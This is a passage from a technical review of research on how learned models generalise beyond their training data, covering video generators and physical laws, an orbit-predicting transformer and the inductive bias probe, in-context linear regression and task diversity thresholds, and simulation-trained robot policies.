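This is probably because the models measure closeness roughly by how many pixels would have to change. Recolouring a ball changes almost every pixel in it, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. To test this, Kang and colleagues used a blue ball and a red ring, since filling in the ring's hole to make a ball changes many pixels. The preference for colour over shape disappeared, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

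In the cart example, the controller's closest fit was the mass that best explained the cart's acceleration. A video model can instead match by appearance, even when the match contradicts the motion in its input.

### Combining familiar events

The video models could combine some familiar events. In each video of one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, or the red ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. When both moved in a test video, the model got both motions right. No training video contained both motions, so the model must have combined parts of different examples.

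A larger experiment used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues reserved ten combinations for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
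|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The set of six combinations already included every pair of object types, so covering every pair was not enough. Kang and colleagues recommend adding more varied combinations over adding more data, but their experiment doesn't separate the two, because every additional combination came with 100,000 more videos. The judges gave their first impressions, so they would probably have missed an object falling slightly too fast.

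The failures again resembled imitation. In one training set, the red ball never appeared in the videos of objects bouncing off a wall. In tests that required both a collision and a bounce, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

### Larger video models

These generators were small and had seen only simple shapes, but a model pretrained on internet video also failed. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned that model, Stable Video Diffusion, on balls moving at constant speed. Its error was 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.36 for a model of 89.5 million parameters trained from scratch. However, the fine-tuning lasted 300,000 steps on a narrow range of speeds, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

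The more recent *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open pretrained models, with up to 14 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. It added noise to forward and reversed versions of 1,232 real videos and measured each model's error in removing the noise. A larger error means, roughly, that the model assigns the video a lower probability, so a model that has learned the order in which events normally happen should have a larger error on the reversed version.

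Several models passed this test more often than chance, though people did better overall. Xie and colleagues then compared videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos without one, such as a car driving along a road. If a model has learned about causes, reversing a video should affect the model more when the video shows a clear cause and effect. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo did well at telling forwards from backwards but poorly on this comparison. They may have learned how motion usually looks in each direction without learning which events cause others.

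Larger models tended to rank higher on the two tests combined, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between parameter count and combined score (1 would mean identical rankings). This is consistent with the finding that size failed to help with unfamiliar speeds, because Xie and colleagues used everyday scenes, which probably resemble the models' training videos, and did not ask the models to continue a motion. Newer models also ranked higher, so size may not be the only cause.

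A model may also contain information about physics that its videos do not reflect. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process of three models in reverse, turning real videos into noise, and recorded the models' internal activations. They trained linear probes on these activations to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. For WAN-1.3B, the probes averaged 81% accuracy. Probes on the compressed video that the model takes as input were only 50% accurate, which is chance, so the information must have arisen inside the diffusion model.

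The same models can generate videos that break physical laws, so they do not always use this information. The probes also learned from labelled examples of possible and impossible events, and telling these apart is easier than predicting a ball's speed. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), video models trained without an explicit physics objective reproduced physical laws to varying degrees. The 2026 results weaken the claim that video models learn no physics, but they do not overturn the finding about unfamiliar speeds.

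### Predicting orbits without needing forces

With planets, the training data left open which of two theories a model would learn. Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both theories predict where a planet will be, but Newton's can also answer questions about other forces and motions.

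Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the transformer could predict a position the way a language model predicts a word.

The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

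The transformer could have reached this accuracy without learning about forces. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a model that could only continue ellipses would have done just as well.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to measure what a pretrained model assumes when it learns a new task from little data. They call these assumptions the model's inductive bias. Unlike a linear probe, the method does not use the model's activations.

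The researchers first postulate a state, the information that should be enough to answer any question about the situation. In a board game, for example, the state could be the board position, which different sequences of moves can produce. They write φ(x) for the state of an input x. They then create many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state. In the simplest version, they randomly label each state 0 or 1. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and have it label inputs that were not in that dataset.

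If the model has learned to think in terms of the postulated state, its copies should give the same label to two inputs in the same state. They should also often give different labels to inputs in different states. Writing m_D(x) for the answer of the copy trained on dataset D, the two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

P is the proportion of cases across all datasets and input pairs. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them.

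Suppose inputs a and b are in state 1, and inputs c and d are in state 2. There are four ways to label the two states. The table shows the answers from three imaginary models for a, b, c and d, in that order.

| Labels for states 1 and 2 | Model that uses the state | Model that places c in state 1 | Model that ignores the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0, 1 | 0011 | 0001 | 0000 |
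| 1, 0 | 1100 | 1110 | 1111 |
| 1, 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the model that misplaces c, a and b agree in all four rows, but c and d agree in only two, so R-IB is 6/8. Of the 16 comparisons between inputs in different states, 12 agree, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16. The model that ignores the input has a perfect R-IB, so both scores are necessary. Even the model that uses the state reaches a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels give two states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

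For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the outputs are continuous. The researchers made 100 datasets, each with 100 examples whose output was a linear function of the state. They compared the fine-tuned transformers with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. Where the oracle gave two orbits similar outputs, the transformers often gave them different ones, and the reverse also happened. The transformer's inductive bias was therefore not towards the Newtonian state.

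### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. An oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar labelled states did well.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

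| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so the differences show only that no short formula described that function well. The formulas may also fit badly. cos(cos(2.19m₁)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, but in the simulated systems 1/r² alone can vary nearly 20,000-fold.

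The test may also have been harder than it looks. The pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Training on positions therefore did little to make the transformer represent planetary masses. As with policies, the fine-tuning task depended on a feature that was close to unmodelled.

Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem. In the larger test, they supplied the true force at two points on every test orbit. Since the masses stay the same along an orbit, the transformer only had to predict how the force changed with distance. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses matter, and its results were no better. The formula recovered from its predictions was m₁/exp(r).

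They also gave the task to three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, but no indication that the values were forces. In Vafa and colleagues' printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and it ends at (−20.28, −15.66). The squared distance from the sun falls from 728.3 to 656.5, so Newton's law predicts a final value of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. One known value is enough for this calculation, but most of the language models' predictions were poor. All three had certainly read about Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems.

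### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two settings with a finite number of states. One was a lattice, a line of up to five positions along which an agent moves left, moves right or stays. The other was Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces on 64 squares. The models learned to predict the next move from the previous ones, and at least 99% of their top predictions were legal in both settings.

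Besides transformers, the researchers tested recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory), and two versions of Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a running summary of the sequence.

| Pretrained model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
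| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The lattice scores are for five positions, and scores were higher with fewer positions. In Othello, a transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 for R-IB and 0.84 for D-IB, so pretraining left R-IB about the same and lowered D-IB.

The models seem to have learned something less detailed than the full board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a model can predict legal moves without telling those boards apart. Vafa and colleagues measured D-IB separately for such pairs, and the transformer scored 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Every architecture scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, in both Othello and the lattice. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to reconstruct the board, it often got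 the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

This is a clear example of a model learning a different family from the one the researchers had in mind. The model groups boards by the information it needed in training, and on a new task it treats boards in the same group as similar. Part of the effect might have another explanation, though, because boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways.

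Pretraining can teach a model something useful about the board even when the model's scores are low. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict whether black or white had more pieces, and the transformer was right 75% of the time without pretraining and 96% with it. They report that models with better probe scores learn such tasks better, but they do not give the signs of the correlations. Among the pretrained models, the RNN had the highest D-IB in Othello and the lowest accuracy on this task.

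### Whether fine-tuning reveals or overwrites

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the model it tests, so a poor score could mean either that the model never represented the state or that fine-tuning damaged an existing representation.

If fine-tuning gradually damages a model, longer fine-tuning should lower R-IB. In Othello, the transformer's R-IB was 0.71 after both 50 and 500 steps, and its D-IB rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The RNN's R-IB, however, fell from 0.76 after 10 steps to 0.55 after 500, so damage remains possible for the RNN. The number of examples mattered more. Going from 10 to 500 examples lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The scores therefore depend on how a model is fine-tuned and are not fixed properties of the pretrained model.

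Vafa and colleagues could accept this, because people use pretrained models by adapting them to new tasks. A good representation of the state is of little practical use if the model loses it as soon as anyone adapts it. But the difference between lacking a representation and losing it during adaptation matters to someone who wants to know what the model learned in pretraining.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the orbit transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, without fine-tuning it. The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each of the 7,000 coordinate bins. They start out random, so the transformer has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its embedding had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit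 turned into four fuzzy clouds.

Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map of space, the transformer could not compute distances, and so could not compute forces. This suggests that fine-tuning was not the main problem. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have handled small differences in position, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses.

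In small experiments on sine waves, the map became more accurate with more data and less accurate with more bins. Its error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data, so ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for the same accuracy. The orbit transformer may therefore have failed more because of how the researchers encoded positions than because of the model's size.

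### Ellipses or forces

Liu and colleagues then gave the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. With a long history of positions as input, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

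The length of the history matters because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration. Two recent positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the transformer needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a long history, it can continue the curve without computing any force.

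This experiment was easier than the original. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and gave the sun the same mass in every system, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, and two positions would not have been enough to work out the mass. Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they already knew the form of the law, so people supplied part of the structure, as they did with the Fourier coordinates for the sine.

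A model could learn the force law and still fail to adapt to a new force. Suppose a thin gas slows the planet, so that it spirals slowly inwards. No single ellipse fits a spiral, so a model that fits ellipses to a long history would make persistent errors. A model that uses the two latest positions would do better, because the difference between them already reflects the speed the planet has lost. Its next prediction would miss only the drag during that step. But it would have no representation of drag, so if it predicted a hundred steps ahead from its own outputs, it would continue along an ellipse and miss the spiral.

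## Transformers that learn a regression task from examples

For linear regression, researchers can calculate what a model would predict if it fitted every new situation to what it learned in training, whereas for videos and orbits they could describe this only roughly.

Each training sequence has a hidden weight vector w, which researchers call a task. The transformer reads pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y is w·x plus random noise. It predicts the y for each new x from the pairs so far. The next sequence usually has a different w, so the transformer has to get its information about w from the examples.

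The training tasks can come from a finite pool, where each w recurs in many sequences with fresh inputs and noise, or from a continuous distribution, where no w recurs.

### Two estimators for the same examples

Suppose that w is equally likely to be any of the M vectors in a pool, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then the posterior mean, an average of the pool's vectors:

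ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

In the pool estimator, Eᵢ is the total squared error of wᵢ on the examples so far, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1.

If each component of w comes instead from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs, y is the vector of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero, and the penalty has less effect as the number of examples grows.

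The two estimators can give very different results. Suppose the pool contains only the weights −1 and +1, the true weight is 3, and there are ten noiseless examples at x = 1, so y is always 3. Both estimators assume a noise variance of 1. The total squared error is 10 × 2² = 40 for +1 and 10 × 4² = 160 for −1, so their relative likelihoods are e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁸⁰, and the pool estimator gives almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 30/(10 + 1) = 2.73.

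| Examples | Pool estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 2.97 |

More examples only make the pool estimator surer of the wrong weight, which is projection in its purest form.

The pool estimator can also be right about a new task by luck. If the true weight is 0 and there is no noise, −1 and +1 fit the examples equally badly, so the estimator returns their average, which is exactly 0. With noise of variance 1, the estimate soon moves towards one member of the pool or the other. After 100 examples, it is above 0.76 or below −0.76 about 92% of the time.

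Ridge regression can also fit only a limited family of functions. With one input, these are the straight lines through the origin, which for the cart means every mass and no friction. Given the cart's accelerations at 10 and 20 N, ridge regression estimates 1/m as 190/501 = 0.379, almost the same as the frictionless least-squares fit. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression has therefore gone beyond its pool, but it could still be projecting onto the linear functions.

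### Going beyond the pool

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on task pools of different sizes, each drawn once from an eight-dimensional Gaussian. Each sequence had 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25. The main transformer had eight layers and saw 128 million sequences, so each task recurred about 2 million times in a pool of 64 and about 3,900 times in a pool of 32,768. The researchers compared its predictions with those of both estimators, on tasks from the pool and on fresh draws from the same Gaussian.

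With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the pool estimator, performing nearly optimally on tasks in the pool and poorly on new ones. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression. The pool estimator also moves towards ridge regression as the pool covers more of the task space, but the transformer needed far fewer tasks to get there.

To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on two and four times as many sequences without adding tasks. The pool estimator has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so more training should bring a transformer closer to it. This happened with pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, additional training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression instead. The researchers call the point between these sizes the task diversity threshold.

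Above the threshold, the transformer does well on new tasks because it does not fully minimise its training loss. This may be because it can't store so many vectors precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by blurring each vector in the pool estimator into a small Gaussian. Even with the best amount of blur, the estimator did worse than the transformer on new tasks.

Another possibility is that training stopped too early. In a smaller transformer with a small pool, the distance from ridge regression fell at first, then rose as the transformer specialized to the pool. With a pool above the threshold, the distance kept falling, even when training lasted four times as long. Much longer training could still reverse this, but there was no sign of a reversal.

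The threshold depended on the transformer and the problem:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Four layers instead of eight, and half the width | Falls to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks |
| 16 or 32 input dimensions instead of eight | Rises from about 2¹⁴ to about 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ |
| More weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) | Falls, but predictions get worse |
| More width or depth in the small transformer | Rises |
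| More width in the main transformer | No change |

The threshold roughly doubles when the number of dimensions doubles, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Azizian and Hasan (2026) note in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that later studies found very different thresholds in other settings, so the exact numbers matter less.

The new tasks in this experiment came from the same Gaussian as the pool. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, transformers above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution. These transformers seem to have learned the distribution the pool came from rather than memorising the pool. The result doesn't show how they would handle tasks from a region that training never sampled.

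### Tasks from a region that training left out

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left such a region out of training. Their tasks were vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained each transformer only on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction, from 15° for a small cap to 180° for the whole sphere. Each sequence contained 50 examples, without noise in the main experiment.

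Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors pointing almost directly away from the pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

The change came near 120° in both ten and three dimensions, although a 120° training cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions and only 75% in three. Coverage alone therefore does not explain the result. Transformers with two, three and ten layers also changed at about the same angle.

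An ideal Bayesian learner that assumed all tasks lay inside the cap could at best choose the closest vector in it. For a 120° cap and a task at 175°, that vector is 55° away, which gives a mean squared error of 0.85. The transformers trained on large caps had much lower errors, so they were not projecting onto the cap.

Goddard and colleagues also report some generalisation from caps of 45° and above, because those transformers beat the Bayesian learner at 175°. This is weaker evidence, since a transformer could beat the Bayesian learner by falling back to a constant, as many image networks do. The closest vector in a 45° cap is 130° from the task and gives an error of 3.29, while always answering zero gives an error of 1.

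The number of tasks mattered as well as their variety. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on 4 to 2,048 tasks each, using caps of different sizes. With too few tasks, transformers failed even on new tasks inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded only inside it. They needed both a large cap and many tasks to succeed on the rest of the sphere.

After training on caps of about 45° or more, the transformers also solved tasks with weight vectors shorter than 1. Goddard and colleagues claim this success only for shorter vectors. Ordinary least squares would work at any length, because doubling every y doubles the estimate. It would also have no error after ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, whereas even the most general transformers still had a small error. The transformers therefore learned something close to least squares over a limited range.

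Generalising to directions that training never used is harder. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses linear attention, a simplified form of the main operation in a transformer. If the training tasks lie in several subspaces, the best linear attention model generalises to any combination of their directions, including combinations absent from training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, in its setting, the model can generalise only to combinations of the training directions.

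For example, suppose that some training tasks use only the first of three inputs and the rest use only the second. The model can then handle a task that uses both, but not one that uses the third. The third input's weight was zero in every training task, so that input is an unmodelled feature.

Full transformers seem to need more than this. The vectors in even a narrow cap span all ten dimensions, yet transformers trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager, in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to those in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar failure as evidence that such transformers do not carry out least squares at all. That seems right if "least squares" means the exact algorithm, which would work in every direction.

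### Functions of an unfamiliar kind

The tasks so far were all linear. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on more than one kind of function, then tested them on kinds that were not in the training data.

In one experiment, half of a transformer's training functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. Given 16 examples of a function, the transformer predicted about as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone. When a function used about four inputs, the transformer's predictions fell between those of the two transformers trained on a single kind. This could have meant that transformers can blend the kinds of function they have learned.

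A test on functions of one variable counts against that. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted both well. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they became erratic and did not follow the examples.

Given the same sum, a transformer trained only on lines roughly predicted the line of best fit, which is projection. The transformer trained on both lines and sine waves neither adapted nor predicted the best-fitting line or sine wave, so training on more kinds of function had made its behaviour less orderly.

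The transformers did better on functions that were rare in training than on functions that were absent from it. The sine waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformers handled fairly unusual frequencies but failed at extreme ones.

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that transformers more consistently fitted new tasks to the structure they had learned. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (linear functions of the squared inputs) and one on small ReLU networks, all with 20 inputs. They tested each transformer on all three kinds of function. For comparison, they took an ordinary model of the kind each transformer had trained on and fitted it to the same examples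 by gradient descent.

The transformer's error on unfamiliar functions approached the comparison model's error as the number of examples grew. A transformer trained on linear functions therefore did about as well on quadratic functions as a linear model would.

The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also showed a peak in error on unfamiliar functions when the number of examples reached 20, the number of input variables. A linear model with 20 weights can usually fit 20 examples exactly, whatever function produced them. If that function isn't linear, the exact fit often requires extreme weights, which give bad predictions for new inputs. With more examples, an exact fit becomes impossible and the weights become less extreme.

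The peak is good evidence of projection, because a transformer that had worked out the new function should not get worse at 20 examples. It also makes up for a weakness in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues compared only the models' average errors, which can be the same even when the predictions differ. Raventós and colleagues compared the predictions themselves.

Wang and colleagues trained another transformer on all three kinds of function. They tested it on square roots, cubics, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with sigmoid units. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialists, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. They also proved that an idealised learner trained on a mixture of linear tasks uses the examples to shift weight towards the tasks that predict them best and whose typical inputs resemble the new inputs. It works like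 the pool estimator, with clusters of tasks in place of single vectors.

This transformer handled sums of two kinds of function, while the one trained on lines and sine waves did not. This is probably because small ReLU networks can approximate many functions, including sums of the other two kinds, whereas neither a line nor a sine wave comes close to an even mixture of both.

### Retrieving a task or learning one

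These results bear on the distinction in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) between learning a new task from a prompt and recovering one from training. A familiar test seems to show that language models can learn a new task. A prompt labels film reviews "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative", and the model labels the next review correctly, though it has probably never seen those labels used that way.

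Wang and colleagues argue that the model can solve this by retrieval. It can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so it only has to find a similar review in the prompt and copy its label. They built a numerical version in which a hidden linear function sorted the inputs into groups with arbitrary labels. Of three transformers, only the one trained with the widest range of labels could use labels it had never seen, so retrieval was itself a skill learned from varied training.

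All three transformers failed when the sorting rule changed from linear to quadratic, although the correct label would usually have been in the prompt. They could attach new labels to a known kind of rule but could not learn a new kind of rule.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the difference inside the network. When a transformer recognises a training task, its activations combine task vectors, which are patterns that represent known tasks. A transformer can also calculate an answer directly from the statistics of the examples, as ridge regression does. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that if new tasks vary in more ways than the known task vectors can express, a transformer that calculates directly must have activations outside the space those vectors span. Such activations would be a sign that the transformer is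 doing more than combining known tasks, but not that it has gone beyond linear functions.

### Tasks to which training gave no probability

A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each task by how well the task explains the examples. It can therefore learn a task with a small prior probability, though slowly, but it can never learn one whose prior probability is zero, however many examples it sees.

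Azizian and Hasan give a bound on how slowly an ideal learner learns a task from examples. With T examples, the part of the bound that depends on the training distribution is proportional to ln(1/π)/T, where π is the density of that distribution at the true task. Suppose the task is a single weight of 10 and the training distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. If the distribution is Gaussian, ln(1/π) is 50.9. If it is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often, ln(1/π) is 9.7. The learner therefore needs about five times as many examples with the Gaussian to make this part of the bound equally small.

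A transformer needs more training tasks to learn a distribution when extreme values are frequent. In Azizian and Hasan's linear regression experiments, transformers trained on an unlimited supply of tasks from such a distribution did worse on tasks near its centre and better on distant ones. The advantage on distant tasks disappeared when the number of training tasks was small.

They also show that the ideal learner's error need not vanish when the density at the true task is zero. Trained transformers can do better. When Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on large caps, the transformers also solved tasks outside the caps, even though those tasks had zero probability in training. The results of Raventós and colleagues are easier to reconcile with the theory, because their new tasks had a positive density under the Gaussian that produced the pool.

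Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe how a learner can perform a task to which it assigns zero probability, if the task consists of familiar steps. An ideal learner can never select such a task as a whole, but it can carry out each step separately if someone supplies the plan. The errors add up, so a task of four steps with a 5% error rate each could fail up to 20% of the time.

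The experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on seven-digit addition. A good plan needs only shorter additions. For example, to add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678, the model can set aside the last digits, add 123,456 and 234,567 to get 358,023, and multiply by 10. It then adds 7 and 8 to get 15 and combines the two results into 3,580,245. With a bad plan, which included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, the model did worse than when it answered directly.

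The comparison favours the good plan, because Tong and colleagues gave the model 10,000 extra training examples for each of that plan's operations and none for the seven-digit steps. They also wrote both plans themselves. Neither their theory nor this experiment addresses how to find the right decomposition, which may be the hardest part of a new task.

### What carries over to language models

The task diversity threshold cannot be given as a number for language models, because nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. Raventós and colleagues make this point, although they suggest that moderate diversity may be enough for many language tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make the regression task more like language by dividing numbers into bins, as in the orbit experiments, but the transformer barely learned, so they could not test whether their findings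 hold in that format.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. They assigned one of ten label words to each of a set of random words, using a random linear rule applied to the numbers that represent each word in the model. The model's accuracy at predicting the labels stayed close to 10%, which is chance. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs, so that it could look up the answer. A small transformer trained on the rule-based task learned to do it, so the task was possible in principle. But Llama-3-8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, and a random rule over so many numbers is much harder to infer than most rules in a real prompt.

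They also asked for familiar answers in an unfamiliar form. In one task, the model had to translate an English word into French and spell the translation backwards, so "hello" becomes "ruojnob". Llama-3-8B tended to reverse the English word instead. Simple reversal is probably more common in its training text, so this looks like projection onto a more familiar task.

Other studies found that language models could learn various numerical functions from prompts. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may have included similar functions. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely check it, and one could say the same about almost any success.

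The idea that examples select among known tasks also seems to apply to language models. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so a model can't infer from them which answer to give for the United States. Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". Tong and colleagues compared these two kinds of examples, using countries and sports, on two versions of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. With eight ambiguous examples, the smaller version was 16% accurate and the larger one 20%. With eight examples that fit only one rule, they were 56% and 60% accurate.

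Examples can also override a misleading symbol. Tong and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3 model sums with the wrong sign, such as 123 × 456 = 579. Early examples each changed the probability of the correct digits considerably, and later ones changed it less. When the wrong sign varied between examples, the probability kept making large jumps even after many examples. In both cases the model could already add, so at most it had to learn what the sign meant in that prompt.

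## Robots trained in simulation and sent into the real world

A robot whose policy has a memory can use its record of motor commands and sensor readings to work out what kind of environment it is in, much as a transformer can infer a function from pairs of numbers. But the robot has to produce its own examples, and a bad estimate can make it fall before it has collected many. Researchers also have no formula like ridge regression for what an ideal hand or leg would do, so they have to rely more on measuring performance and on experiments that interfere with the policy.

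Training a policy on a real robot is slow and can damage the robot, so engineers often train in simulation with domain randomisation, which varies some of the simulator's parameters. Those parameters roughly define the family of environments that the policy learns to handle.

### A hand that turns a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a policy trained to solve the puzzle with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out, either by rotating the top face or by flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy learned entirely in simulation, from about 13,000 years of experience.

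The policy was an LSTM. It received noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube, along with the next goal, but not the cube's size, the cube's mass or the strength of gravity. It could infer these only from how the cube moved.

The researchers' training method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment, which they matched to measurements of the real hand. The algorithm then gives each physical parameter a range. From time to time it sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. It widens that parameter's range if the average result is good enough and narrows it if the average is too poor. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

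Akkaya and colleagues expected that a network would lack the capacity to memorise a solution for every environment, so it would have to learn to identify the environment while acting in it. Raventós and colleagues later found something similar in regression, where transformers learned to solve tasks outside their training pool once that pool was large enough.

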